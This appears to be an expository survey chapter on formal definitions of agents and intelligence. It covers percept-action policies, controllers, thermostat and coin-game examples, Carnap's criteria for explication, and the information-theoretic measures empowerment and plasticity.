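# Formal definitions of intelligence and agency: perception and action, goals, and reward

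## What a definition of an agent has to settle

An agent, in the broadest sense, is a system that acts. Economists apply the term to people and firms that make choices, biologists to organisms, and computer scientists to programs and robots. Theorists of agency try to define exactly which systems are agents, in terms general enough to cover animals, companies and machines.

Researchers have never agreed on a definition of an agent. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* (2025) quotes a popular 1999 textbook on the lack of any "universally accepted definition", and Wooldridge and Jennings wrote much the same in 1995. *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) still lists as an open question which ingredients of an agent are necessary. The definition determines which systems a theorem about agents covers and what we can infer about something from calling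 it an agent.

### Agency and intelligence

The phrase "intelligent agent" combines two separate questions. Agency concerns whether something is an agent at all, and intelligence concerns how well it does as one. Something that does very badly may still be an agent, just as someone who loses every game of chess is still playing chess.

The textbook chapter *What is Artificial Intelligence?* separates the question of what counts as an agent from the question of how intelligent it is. It defines an agent as anything that acts in an environment, and its examples include worms, thermostats, companies and countries. It then treats intelligence as a matter of degree, which depends on factors such as whether the agent learns from experience and whether its actions suit its circumstances and goals. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) also defines agents first. It counts any rule for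 choosing actions given what has happened so far as an agent, even an algorithm that prints the digits of √e, and it measures intelligence by scoring that rule. An agent that acts at random still gets a score, near the bottom of the scale.

Conversely, some definitions allow a system to be capable without being an agent. *When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (2026) requires five elements for agency, including a standing intent and the revision of behaviour after feedback. A system without them may optimise or respond, but it is not an agent. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) makes a similar distinction based on goals. It does not count a language model trained only to match the distribution of human text as goal-directed, because such a model has no preference among outcomes in the world.

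Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) write in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent* that the relationship between intelligence and agency is not yet well understood, and they leave open whether either requires the other. The two are linked in at least one way, because judging how well a system is doing requires a goal, and a definition of agency that mentions no goal does not supply one.

### Where the goal sits

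Three accounts of what an agent is run through the literature.

- On the **perception-action account**, an agent is anything that receives percepts (inputs from its environment) and selects actions.
- On the **goal-based account**, an agent must also pursue some outcome.
- On the **reward-based account**, the outcome it pursues is always the same: to maximise a number that it receives as part of its percepts.

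The perception-action account of an agent, given in Russell and Norvig's standard textbook, does not include goals. *Fully Autonomous AI Agents Should Not be Developed* (2025) presents the textbook's wording alongside a rival definition from Castelfranchi (1995), in which an agent's behaviour is "goal-oriented" toward a certain state of the world.

Writers who require a goal disagree about where to find it. The working definition in *Formal approaches to a definition of agents* (2017) requires perception, action and goal-directedness, but the goal can be anything. *Discovering Agents* (2022) treats goal-directedness as a property of the system. Humans qualify because they would usually change their behaviour if they learned that their actions now had different consequences. *Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) treats it as part of an observer's description of the system. The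 observer describes the system both as a device that turns inputs into outputs and as an agent that optimises something, then calculates how probable each description is given what the system has done.

In the reward-based account, the agent's goal comes from outside it. Hamidi and Deacon (2025), in *Illuminating the Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning under Evolutionary Light*, list the view of the agent as a reward maximiser among the core tenets of reinforcement learning, the study of systems that learn from reward signals. Legg and Hutter compare the arrangement to training an animal. The animal always wants treats, but the trainer decides what earns one, so the same fixed goal can represent almost any task. They admit that putting the reward in the environment is partly a convenience, since reward is an interpretation of the state of the world, and in humans that interpretation happens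 inside the body, as with the pain of touching something hot. They say a more accurate model would have a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment. But they rule out giving the agent full control of its own reward, because the perfect agent would then set it to the maximum and leave it there.

### The vocabulary in one small game

Legg and Hutter illustrate their framework with a simple game that can introduce all the terms needed later. In each round, a machine tosses two 50-cent coins, and the player guesses how many heads will show (0, 1 or 2) before the coins settle. The player keeps both coins, worth a dollar in total, if the guess is right and gets nothing otherwise.

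The player's guess is the **action**. The **percept** is what the player receives in return, which is the number of heads and a reward of a dollar or nothing. The **history** is the sequence of all actions and percepts so far. After two rounds, it might be that the player guessed 1, saw one head and won a dollar, then guessed 1 again, saw two heads and won nothing.

A **policy** is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each action, after every possible history. It is written π(a | h), the probability of action a given history h. "Always guess 1" is a policy, and so is "guess whatever number came up last time". *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* stresses that a policy, as a mapping, is abstract, unlike the program that implements it. A **controller** is the mechanism that carries out a policy, including any memory it needs. Very different controllers can carry out the same policy.

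The **environment** is the corresponding rule for percepts. It gives the probability μ(x | h, a) of each next percept x after every history h and action a. Two fair coins have four equally likely results, two of which show exactly one head, so a guess of 1 wins half the time and guesses of 0 and 2 each win a quarter of the time.

The **expected value** of a policy in an environment is the total reward it earns there on average, V = E(r₁ + r₂ + r₃ + …), where rᵢ is the reward in round i. Over a hundred rounds with fair coins, the expected value is 50 dollars for "always guess 1" and 25 dollars for "always guess 2". If the game never ends, both sums grow without limit. The usual remedy is to multiply a reward i rounds away by γⁱ, where γ is between 0 and 1. At γ = 0.95, a dollar ten rounds away counts as about 60 cents, and a dollar a hundred rounds away as about 0.6 cents.

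A **utility function** also assigns numbers, but it scores outcomes or whole histories by how well they meet a goal, which need not be the reward. Suppose the player is a parent who wants a child to keep the coins. The parent's utility function gives 1 for each lost round and 0 for each win. The coins and the dollar payouts work as before, but the best policy is now to guess 0 or 2, which loses three rounds in four.

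The last two terms concern how much of the past matters. In a **Markov decision process** (MDP), the next state and reward depend only on the present state and action. The game with fair coins is a trivial MDP with a single state, because no earlier toss affects the next one. Orseau and colleagues use a more complex MDP in their experiments, in which a triangle moves about a grid and the state is its row and column.

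In a **partially observable MDP** (POMDP), the agent cannot see the whole state. Suppose that before the game someone filled the machine with either all fair coins (probability 3/4) or all coins that land heads nine times in ten (probability 1/4). The kind of coin is part of the state, but the player never sees it directly. *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* represents this sort of gap with a "perceptual filter" between the environment's state and the percept.

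The player's best guess now depends on the player's history. In the opening round, a guess of 1 wins with probability 0.42 and a guess of 2 with probability 0.39, so 1 is the better guess. If two heads come up, the probability that the coins are biased rises from 0.25 to about 0.52. A guess of 2 then wins with probability 0.54, against 0.33 for a guess of 1. The new history changes the best action even though the available actions and the hidden state are the same as before.

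### Six cases

Problems with a definition of agency often become clear only when someone applies it to a particular object. Six objects will serve as test cases here, starting with three thermostats. Each thermostat receives a temperature reading and can send the heater one of two actions, "heat" or "off".

| Thermostat | Reading below 20 °C | Reading of 20 °C or above |
|---|---|---|
| Working | heat | off |
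| Wired in reverse | off | heat |
| Stuck on "heat" | heat | heat |

The working thermostat keeps the room near 20 °C. The reversed one responds to its readings just as reliably, but it lets a cold room get colder and heats a warm one. The stuck one takes the same action whatever the reading. Comparing the first two rows isolates the effect of actions on the room, and comparing either with the third isolates the influence of percepts on actions.

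The fourth case is a rock on a slope. It has no sensor or switch, but the ground pushes on it and it moves. To call it an agent, we have to say what its percepts and actions are; otherwise, we have to say which part of the definition excludes it.

The fifth example is a chess program. It receives the opponent's moves and sends its own, and it may beat every human. Legg and Hutter use IBM's Deep Blue to show how narrow such skill can be. If the rules of chess changed, the former world champion Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked it. The example also raises the question of whether winning is the program's goal or its programmers'.

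The sixth is a table that lists a reply to every possible history. The philosopher Ned Block described a machine like this, which stores so many ready answers that it could in theory pass for a human in conversation. A table for any interesting task would be too large to build. Even the coin game has nine combinations of guess and result in each round, so ten rounds produce 9¹⁰ histories, about 3.5 billion. In principle, though, the table can copy the policy of any player who follows a fixed rule, without working anything out.

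### Judging a definition

Rudolf Carnap, a philosopher of science who faced the same problem with "probability", thought it was a mistake to ask which definition is correct. He called the task explication, which means replacing a vague everyday concept with a more exact one. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Rudolf Carnap* explains, an explication can only be more or less suitable for a purpose. Carnap offered four criteria for judging an explication, each a matter of degree.

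*Similarity* means that the new concept can replace the old one in most cases where people used it. Chen (2026), in *On the universal definition of intelligence*, imagines defining intelligence as the time someone takes to run 100 metres. This definition would be exact but would miss what people mean by the word. Still, a less similar concept is sometimes better. The everyday concept of fish once included whales, and biologists improved it by excluding them. *Exactness* means that the rules for using the concept are precise enough to connect it with the rest of a science. *Fruitfulness* means that the concept is useful for stating general laws or theorems. *Simplicity* has the lowest priority, so a definition should be only as simple as the other three criteria allow.

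The criteria conflict with one another. *A General Theory of Intelligence* points out that an exact and simple definition often departs from the word's ordinary meaning, while a theory that keeps the everyday usage may be too uncertain to yield anything. The criteria also don't determine a single definition. Wang (2019), in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence*, uses them to define intelligence as adaptation with insufficient knowledge and resources, while Chen uses the same four to define it as the ability to predict the future and benefit from the predictions.

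Peter Strawson objected that replacing a concept changes the subject. If someone wonders whether a dog acts for reasons, an exact definition of agency may answer a different question. Carnap replied that many such questions are difficult because ordinary language is vague, and that they disappear once someone states them precisely. His own work on probability suggests also checking whether rival definitions describe the same concept. Chen recounts that Carnap found the rival definitions of probability were explicating two different concepts, the degree to which evidence confirms a claim and the long-run frequency of an event. People who argue about the word "agent" may likewise be using it for more than one concept.

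A definition states what a property is, while a test is a procedure for finding out whether something has it. In Turing's test, a judge holds a typed conversation and tries to tell a machine from a human. The test can give a wrong result without settling what intelligence is. Legg and Hutter mention a human who failed because a judge thought nobody could know so much about Shakespeare. Their own measure is an exact definition, but nobody can use it as a test as it stands because it depends on a quantity that no computer can calculate exactly.

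Even thermostats show the gap between defining agency and testing for it. In a room that never gets above 19 °C, a working thermostat and one stuck on "heat" send the same action at every step, so no observer could distinguish them by their recorded actions. Their policies still differ, because a policy also covers histories that never happen.

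## Agents as functions from percepts to actions

The best-known definition of an agent in artificial intelligence comes from Russell and Norvig's textbook. Its chapter *Intelligent Agents* defines an agent as anything that "can be viewed as perceiving its environment through sensors" and acting on it through actuators. A person senses with eyes and acts with hands, a robot uses cameras and motors, and a program receives keystrokes and displays text.

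Russell and Norvig argue that if we know which action an agent would choose after every possible sequence of percepts, we know "more or less everything" about it. They call this mapping the agent function. In principle, an experimenter could write it out as a table by trying every percept sequence on the agent and recording what it does. If the agent acts partly at random, the experimenter would have to try each sequence many times to find the probability of each action.

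Russell and Norvig's running example is a vacuum cleaner in a world of two squares, A and B. It perceives which square it is on and whether that square is dirty. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise, it moves to the other square. This program fits in three lines, but a table that lists an action for every percept sequence needs 4 rows for the first step, 16 for the second and 64 for the third.

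### Transductions and controllers

Poole and Mackworth give a more formal version in *Agents and Environments*. Time runs in steps 0, 1, 2 and so on. A *percept trace* gives the percept the agent receives at each step, and a *command trace* gives the command it sends. In this definition, the agent's action is the command, whatever its result. For example, a household program might send the command to buy 12 rolls of toilet paper and get none because the shop has run out.

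A **transduction** is a function from the history at each step, including the present percept, to the command at that step, so it is the same as a deterministic policy. It must be causal, meaning that no command can depend on later percepts. For example, a thermostat can switch the heater on early because it has received a forecast of frost, but it can't respond to the frost itself before sensing it.

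A real device can't consult its whole history. It has only its present percept and whatever it has stored, which Poole and Mackworth call its *belief state*. They use "belief" very broadly, and a belief state can be as simple as a counter. A controller consists of two functions, where s is the present belief state and p is the present percept:

- remember(s, p) gives the next belief state.
- command(s, p) gives the command to send now.

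Suppose the household program should buy four dozen rolls whenever it has fewer than five dozen and the price is below 90% of the average over the last 20 days. One controller stores all 20 prices. A simpler one stores only an estimate of the average and moves it a twentieth of the way toward each new price. This gives recent prices more weight, so the simpler controller carries out a slightly different transduction.

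### A thermostat in full

For the working thermostat, call a reading below 20 °C "cold" and any other reading "warm". The thermostat needs only one belief state, s:

remember(s, cold) = s  
remember(s, warm) = s  
command(s, cold) = heat  
command(s, warm) = off

If the readings are cold, cold, warm, cold, the thermostat sends heat, heat, off, heat. Swapping the two commands gives the reversed thermostat, and making both commands "heat" gives the stuck one.

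Wooldridge, in a chapter also called *Intelligent Agents*, gives the thermostat as an example of a *purely reactive* agent, which responds only to the present. He also uses it to distinguish percepts from states of the world. Suppose the only two facts of interest are whether the room is warm enough and whether John Major is prime minister. The world then has four possible states, but the thermostat has only two percepts, warm enough or not, so its actions cannot depend on who is prime minister.

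Many real thermostats do have a simple memory, which stops the heater from switching on and off every few seconds. Suppose one turns the heater on below 19 °C, turns it off above 21 °C, and otherwise leaves it as it was. It needs two belief states:

| Belief state | Below 19 °C | 19 to 21 °C | Above 21 °C |
|---|---|---|---|
| On | heat; stay in "on" | heat; stay in "on" | off; change to "off" |
| Off | heat; change to "on" | off; stay in "off" | off; stay in "off" |

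This thermostat's action at 20 °C depends on which limit the temperature last crossed, so describing it requires a function of the percept history, not just the present percept.

### How much the form covers

Even a very small agent has many possible policies. Take an agent with two percepts and two actions that runs for three steps. It may have received any of 2 percept sequences by the first step, 4 by the second and 8 by the third, so its policy must assign an action to each of 14 sequences. With two possible actions for each, there are 2¹⁴ = 16,384 deterministic policies. The agent's earlier actions do not add to the count, because the policy and the percepts determine them.

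In general, with |P| percepts and |A| actions over T steps, there are

N = |P| + |P|² + … + |P|ᵀ

percept sequences and |A|ᴺ deterministic policies. If the small system runs for ten steps, N is 2,046 and the number of policies has 616 digits.

Only four of the 16,384 policies apply one fixed rule to the current percept at every step. These are the three thermostats from the test cases and a fourth that is stuck on "off". Eight policies, including the two stuck thermostats, ignore the percepts and follow a fixed sequence of actions. All the others use earlier percepts or the step number.

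Learning fits into this form because a policy responds to whole histories. A player in the coin game might always guess the number that has come up most often so far. The player may respond differently to the same latest toss in round 2 and in round 200, but the rule from histories to guesses never changes. Communication fits too, since messages the agent receives are percepts and messages it sends are actions.

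To include randomness, we replace each action in the table with a probability for every possible action. The percepts then no longer determine the agent's earlier actions, so the policy must be defined for histories that include those actions. The three-step system has 2 + 8 + 32 = 42 such histories.

Russell and Norvig show how randomness can help a simple agent. Suppose the vacuum cleaner loses its location sensor and perceives only "clean" or "dirty". If it always moves left from a clean square, it gets stuck in A, and if it always moves right, it gets stuck in B. If it flips a coin, it reaches the other square in two moves on average. A cleaner with just enough memory to alternate between left and right would need at most two moves.

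With unlimited memory, a controller can produce any causal behaviour in discrete steps. Its belief state can be the full history, with "remember" adding each new step and "command" giving the right action for the updated history. Conversely, Wooldridge notes that any agent with an internal state behaves like some function from percept sequences to actions. Describing an agent by its memory therefore covers no more behaviour than describing it by its history.

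Finite memory excludes some policies. Suppose a device has to heat exactly when it has received more cold readings than warm ones since it started. No controller with a fixed number of belief states, n, can do this forever. If it is started afresh n + 1 times and receives one cold reading in the first run, two in the second, and so on, two of the runs must leave it in the same state, because there are more runs than states. Suppose those runs had j and k cold readings, with j less than k. If j warm readings then follow in both runs, the controller must send the same action at the end of each. But the right action is "off" in the run with j cold readings, where the counts are equal, and "heat" in the run with k, where there are still more cold readings than warm ones.

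A device that heats whenever the number of cold readings is odd needs only two belief states, so the difficulty comes from the unlimited count, not from using the past. The difficulty also disappears if the device runs for a fixed time, because there are then only finitely many histories to tell apart. Poole and Mackworth add that a controller with an unbounded but countable number of states can compute anything that a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer with unlimited memory) can. *A Systematic Approach to Artificial Agents* (Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic, 2009) matches kinds of agent to kinds of machine. Reflexes need no memory, simple tasks may need only a fixed number of states, and agents that draw inferences need the power of a Turing machine.

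### The breadth objection

This definition requires so little that it includes many things. The first edition of Poole and Mackworth's *Artificial Intelligence: foundations of computational agents* lists the wind, gravity and a lamp as agents, along with people, dogs and robots. The third edition drops the wind and gravity but keeps the lamp. The wind, gravity and a lamp all fit the definition. A lamp, for example, maps the position of its switch to light or no light, and gravity maps the positions of bodies to forces.

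Franklin and Graesser (1996), in *Is it an Agent, or just a Program?*, object that the definition makes every program an agent if the environment is whatever supplies its input and receives its output. Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde (2009), in *Defining Agency*, trace the problem to words such as "sensing" and "action", which most definitions of an agent leave undefined. Someone who doubts that a lamp is an agent will also doubt that it perceives its switch. In Carnap's terms, the formal version is exact and simple, but it is far from how people use the word "agent".

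Russell and Norvig describe the notion of an agent as "a tool for analyzing systems" and do not claim that it divides the world into agents and everything else. We could view a pocket calculator as an agent that chooses to display "4" after the percepts "2 + 2 =", but doing so would hardly help us understand calculators. Viewing an automated taxi as an agent is more useful, because its designers have to work out what it should do in a huge range of situations.

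This reply is consistent, but it relies on a judgement of usefulness to decide what counts as an agent, which people expect the definition to do. If two engineers disagree about whether a thermostat is worth treating as an agent, the definition cannot settle the disagreement. The reply also implies that we learn almost nothing about a system from being told that it is an agent.

Another reply is to keep the broad definition but divide agents into two kinds. Poole and Mackworth distinguish *purposive* agents, which prefer some states of the world and act to achieve them, from all others, which they call "nature". A thermostat has a built-in preference for a comfortable room, although the preference is really its designer's. They call this distinction a modelling assumption too, since it may suit one application to treat a dog as purposive and another as part of nature.

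The distinction separates a robot from the wind only by using preferences, which are not part of a transduction. The second edition of their book, in *Agents Situated in Environments*, does list goals and preferences among the things that determine what an agent does. Anyone who uses them to exclude the wind from the agents of interest has adopted the goal-based account for those agents, while still calling the others "agents".

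Some authors add conditions to the definition. *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition* recounts four that Wooldridge and Jennings proposed in 1995: autonomy, social ability, timely responses to the environment, and initiative in pursuing goals. In his later chapter, Wooldridge requires only autonomy of agents in general and adds the other three for intelligent agents. He calls a system autonomous if it acts without intervention from humans or other systems and controls its own internal state and behaviour.

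Requiring autonomy excludes less than one might expect. Wooldridge's first example of an agent is a thermostat, and gravity also acts without human intervention. His definition excludes gravity by restricting agents to computer systems with "design objectives".

Franklin and Graesser require an agent to sense and act on its environment over time, in pursuit of its own agenda, and in a way that affects what it senses later. A payroll program is not an agent because its output does not normally affect its later input, and because it runs once and then stops until someone calls it again. An ordinary spell checker is not an agent for the same reasons, but one that monitors typing and corrects mistakes as they occur might be. Whether a system is an agent also depends on its environment, so a robot with only visual sensors is not an agent in the dark.

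In the perception-action form, the feedback condition requires that at least one action change the probability of some later percept. The "its own agenda" condition is harder to express in this form because it introduces a goal. A thermostat and a bacterium meet both conditions and so count as agents, and Franklin and Graesser concede that their class of agents is probably too large to be useful without further restrictions.

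*The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted* gives a much stricter definition, which requires a system to make lasting changes to its environment, pursue goals through multi-step plans, and track the state of its environment between interactions. No thermostat meets all three conditions. But planning concerns how a system arrives at its actions, so we cannot tell from the policy alone whether a system meets this definition.

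### Swapping the agent and the environment

The functional form does not identify which part of a situation is the agent, even where everyone agrees that one is present. A policy assigns probabilities to actions after each history, and an environment assigns them to percepts. Abel, Bowling and colleagues (2025), in *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment*, point out that these definitions are symmetric, so swapping the sets of actions and percepts turns every agent into an environment and vice versa. *Representation and Invariance in Reinforcement Learning* (2021) gives similarly parallel definitions, in which the agent and the environment take turns adding to a shared history.

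A thermostat and its room show the consequences. Suppose the room warms by one degree after "heat" and cools by one degree after "off", within limits of 10 and 30 °C. We can write the room as a controller, with "heat" and "off" as its percepts, "cold" and "warm" as its actions, and its temperature T as its belief state. Between those limits:

remember(T, heat) = T + 1  
remember(T, off) = T − 1

The command is "cold" if the new temperature is below 20 °C and "warm" otherwise. If temperature is measured in whole degrees, the room has 21 belief states and the thermostat has one, so the room is the more sophisticated agent when judged by form alone.

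The symmetry is harmless in chess, where both players are agents and each is part of the other's environment, but it is a problem for the thermostat, because hardly anyone thinks that a room controls its thermostat by sending it temperatures.

Requiring influence in both directions does not solve this problem. Abel and colleagues tentatively suggest that a system is an agent if and only if its percepts influence its actions and its actions influence its percepts. They measure the first influence as plasticity and the second as empowerment, both in bits. They prove that the agent's plasticity equals the environment's empowerment, and that the agent's empowerment equals the environment's plasticity. So if the thermostat has some of each, the room must too, and both are agents under this definition.

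We need some fact besides their mutual influence to tell the agent from the environment. *A Minimum Relative Entropy Principle for Learning and Acting* (2008) models both as input-output systems and distinguishes them by convention: the agent is the system a designer will construct, and the environment is the system the agent has to control. This convention works well in engineering, where someone designs one side and takes the other as given, but we can't use it to decide whether the bacterium or the pond is the agent.

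Barandiaran and colleagues distinguish an agent from its environment by requiring the agent to be an active source of what happens between them, but they find this hard to make precise. If the agent is the side that supplies the energy, a bird gliding on the wind isn't acting, even though it steers with small movements of its wings. We could instead measure statistically how much each side influences the other, but the usual measures assume fairly stable and simple relationships.

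By their own definition, an agent is an autonomous organisation that regulates its exchanges with its environment and helps to sustain itself by doing so. This definition counts the bacterium as an agent but not the pond. It also excludes all the thermostats, since none of them sustains itself by controlling the heater. The reward-based account breaks the symmetry between agent and environment more simply, by stipulating that only one of them receives a reward.

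### The six cases

All six test cases satisfy the bare definition, and the added conditions exclude only some of them:

| Case | Receives percepts and sends actions | Influence in both directions | Franklin and Graesser's conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Working thermostat | yes | yes | yes |
| Reversed thermostat | yes | yes | depends on its agenda |
| Stuck thermostat | yes | no | no |
| Rock on a slope | yes | yes | no |
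| Chess program | yes | yes | yes |
| Table of replies | yes | yes | yes, if it has a designed-in goal |

The stuck thermostat satisfies the bare definition because a function that always gives the same output is still a function. Burgin and Dodig-Crnkovic classify such systems as "inactive agents", which do the same thing whatever happens around them. Anyone who objects to counting the stuck thermostat as an agent can exclude it by requiring percepts to make a difference to actions.

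The rock meets that requirement. Its percept is the push it gets from the ground, its action is its movement, and the laws of mechanics determine its policy. Where it rolls also affects the next push it gets. The rock does not fit Franklin and Graesser's definition of an agent because it has no agenda.

The chess program qualifies easily. Its belief state can be the board position and a few facts about earlier moves, such as whether the king has moved. Franklin and Graesser allow a program's agenda to come from its designers, so the designers can supply the goal of winning.

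The table of replies is a policy written out in full. Russell and Norvig give a program for such an agent, which adds each percept to a list and then looks up the action for that list. They calculate that a table for chess would need at least 10¹⁵⁰ entries, while the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰ atoms, but they acknowledge that the table would do exactly what its designers wanted. *Lifeworld Analysis* stresses that a policy is a model of behaviour and not of the processes behind it, so the perception-action account cannot exclude the table. Deciding whether the table lacks something that a thinking player has would require looking at their inner workings.

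The working and reversed thermostats are the hardest pair to tell apart under the account. Each has one belief state, responds to both of its percepts and changes the room's temperature. Swapping the labels "heat" and "off" turns either policy into the other. Only the working thermostat keeps the room comfortable, but to call that a success, we have to know what temperature someone wants.

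## Whether intelligence can be measured without a goal

According to Legg and Hutter, we need a goal to define intelligence, just as we need one to say which thermostat succeeds. Other researchers have proposed formulas that measure what an agent can do or learn without including a goal.

### The argument that goals are needed

Legg and Hutter allow that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" with no objective to apply its intelligence to, or with no desire to affect its surroundings. They set these cases aside within a few lines. Written out in steps, their reasoning is:

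1. If an agent has no objective that it acts on, its intelligence is unobservable.
2. Such intelligence also has no practical consequence, which they consider the more important point.
3. The intelligence worth defining is the kind that we can observe and that makes a practical difference.
4. So a definition of intelligence must include an objective that the agent pursues by interacting with its environment.

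Intelligence might be observable even in a system without an objective. R. R. Gudwin, whom Legg and Hutter quote, thought that testing a system's intelligence requires looking at its structures and algorithms. If he is right, we might be able to tell that an idle system is intelligent by inspecting it, much as a mechanic can tell that a parked car would go fast. Legg and Hutter reply that they don't care whether an agent looks intelligent on the inside. Their reply is a choice about which evidence to use, and it does not show that there is no other evidence.

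Legg and Hutter's own 2007 survey includes a test in which the system needs no objective. Mahoney proposed replacing Turing's test with text compression, because a program that predicts the next character of a text well can store the text in fewer bits. At the time of the survey, the best programs needed about 1.5 bits per character of English, and humans could manage about 1. The program receives no reward, but anyone can observe its score. The tester supplies the standard of success, which is to use fewer bits. Legg and Hutter doubt that a powerful compressor would easily become a general-purpose intelligence. They may be right, but that would not make the compressor's ability unobservable.

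The claim that intelligence has no practical consequences unless the agent has a goal is weak for a similar reason, because the goal can be someone else's. Sailors use a weather model's forecasts, though the model has no objective. Legg and Hutter ask whether a library is intelligent because of all the knowledge it contains, and answer that knowledge counts only if it can serve some purpose, but that purpose could be the reader's.

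Step 3 is a choice about which concept to define. Legg and Hutter treat intelligence as the effect of capacities such as reasoning, planning and learning, not the capacities themselves. On that view, an agent with all of these capacities but no objective isn't intelligent, because it achieves nothing. Someone who identifies intelligence with the capacities would say that the agent is intelligent but doesn't use its intelligence.

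Even Legg and Hutter distinguish intelligence from success. In one of their examples, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" Answering "yes" wins the note and "no" loses it. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player has learned to say "yes" every time, but the questioner will secretly shoot anyone who says "yes" to that one. A less intelligent player who never noticed the pattern might say "no" and survive. "Yes" was still the intelligent answer, given what the player knew. The example still assumes a goal, since "yes" is the intelligent answer only for someone who wants the money.

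The argument therefore supports a weaker conclusion than the one Legg and Hutter draw. We need a standard of success to measure how well a system does, but that standard can be the agent's, its designer's or the tester's. Without one, we might still be able to measure something more modest than intelligence, such as an agent's influence on its surroundings.

### Mutual information and channel capacity

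The main goal-free measures come from information theory. The **entropy** of an uncertain quantity X is the amount of uncertainty about it, in bits:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of about 0.47 bit, because we can usually guess the result.

The **mutual information** between X and Y is the amount by which learning Y reduces uncertainty about X, on average:

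I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

It is zero if the two are independent. It is also symmetric, so it doesn't reveal which of them influences the other.

Suppose someone sends X through a channel, such as a telegraph line, and Y is what arrives. The line may be noisy, so each input x gives each output y with some probability p(y | x). The **channel capacity** is the maximum mutual information between X and Y. *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) explains that the maximum is taken over all probability distributions of inputs, with the channel itself held fixed. A telegraph line therefore has the same capacity whatever its operator sends, even if they send nothing.

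### Empowerment

Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced empowerment in 2005. They treated the environment as a channel, with the agent's actions as the input and a later percept as the output. For n actions followed by a percept Oₙ, empowerment is

E = max I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Oₙ),

where the maximum is over all probability distributions on sequences of n actions. If the actions make no difference, empowerment is zero. If the agent can reliably bring about any one of N distinguishable results, it is log₂ N bits, as *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) points out. Abel and colleagues give the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank than with an empty one because it can reach more places.

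Suppose a thermostat controls a room so small that "heat" always makes the next reading warm and "off" always makes it cold. If we choose between the actions with equal probability, the reading has 1 bit of entropy and identifies the action we chose. The thermostat's empowerment over one step is therefore 1 bit. Suppose instead that draughts and sunshine flip the result 10% of the time. The reading then leaves 0.47 bit of uncertainty about the action, so empowerment falls to 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bit.

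Reversing the thermostat's wiring leaves both figures unchanged. The formula covers every way of choosing the actions, so it doesn't depend on the rule the thermostat follows. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the measure, stresses that it depends only on how an agent could affect the world, whether or not the agent does so. Even the thermostat stuck on "heat" has 1 bit of empowerment if we count "off" as an available action.

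In poker, too, empowerment measures a player's position and not the player's skill. Abel and colleagues note that a player with more chips can make more bets and so has more empowerment. A novice with a large pile of chips therefore has more empowerment than a champion who has nearly run out.

The formula for empowerment contains no variable for a goal, as *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) observes of its own version. But a goal may still enter through the agent's sensors, because the result depends on what the agent can sense. In an example from *Why collective behaviours self-organise to criticality* (2024), a robot can push a box but can't sense where the box is, so pushing it adds nothing to the robot's empowerment. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) goes further and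 describes the sensor as selecting what the agent "seeks to control".

In the larger room, where each action changes the temperature by one degree, five actions starting from 20 °C can lead to six temperatures: 15, 17, 19, 21, 23 or 25 °C. Empowerment over five steps is log₂ 6, or about 2.6 bits, if the sensor reads whole degrees, but 1 bit if it reads only "cold" or "warm". Whoever picks the sensor therefore decides which differences count, though this is less than a goal because it doesn't rank any temperature above another.

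An agent that acts to increase its own empowerment does have a goal. Researchers introduced the measure partly to give agents a motivation that doesn't depend on a particular task. Klyubin and colleagues later showed that an agent using it could balance a pole on a cart without any description of the task. Such an agent's utility function favours states with more options, and the agent may neglect everything else. *Prediction and Empowerment* (2026) constructs a case in which an agent could either resolve a question worth n bits or take control of an irrelevant device with m bits of settings. An agent that maximises empowerment chooses the device and learns nothing about the question.

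Fagan (2026), in *Toward a Physical Theory of Intelligence*, also has to add a goal to get from influence to intelligence. He first calculates how much an agent changes its surroundings compared with a passive object in the same place, which requires no goal. To measure intelligence, however, he keeps only the change relevant to a goal and divides it by the amount of information the agent irreversibly processes. Without the goal, a robot that knocked over a candle and burned down the house could score very highly.

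### Plasticity

Plasticity measures influence in the other direction, from percepts to actions. Abel and colleagues define it using **directed information**, which for n steps is

I(O → A) = Σ I(O₁, …, Oᵢ; Aᵢ | A₁, …, Aᵢ₋₁), summed over i = 1, …, n.

Each term in the sum is the information that the percepts so far provide about the present action, beyond what the earlier actions provide. An agent's plasticity is the largest value of this sum across a chosen set of environments. If the set contains only one environment, plasticity is the influence that percepts actually have on the agent's actions there.

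Abel and colleagues define empowerment with directed information too, building on Capdepuy's 2011 work. In the original formula, the agent commits to n actions in advance. *A Bellman Optimality Equation for Plasticity* (2026) describes Capdepuy's change as adding a feedback loop, so that the agent can respond to percepts along the way. With the newer definition, we can calculate the empowerment of a single policy as well as the maximum over all policies.

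An agent that always does the same thing, like the stuck thermostat, has zero plasticity, and so does one whose actions depend only on the time. In the small room with 10% flips, the working and reversed thermostats each have about 0.47 bit of plasticity per step. Given the last action, the next reading has about 0.47 bit of uncertainty, and the thermostat's response reveals exactly what the reading was. This is true whether the thermostat responds to "cold" with "heat" or "off", because mutual information doesn't depend on how the actions are labeled.

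In the larger room, again with 10% flips, the two thermostats differ in plasticity. The working one keeps the room near 20 °C, so its readings keep changing. The reversed one drives the room towards 10 or 30 °C and then gets the same reading almost every time, so its plasticity falls close to zero. The measure reflects how varied the readings are in a particular room, not comfort, so it doesn't detect success without a goal. If we connect both thermostats to a heater that is itself wired in reverse, the figures swap. If we take the maximum over all environments, the measure is 1 bit per step for both thermostats, the most that two actions allow.

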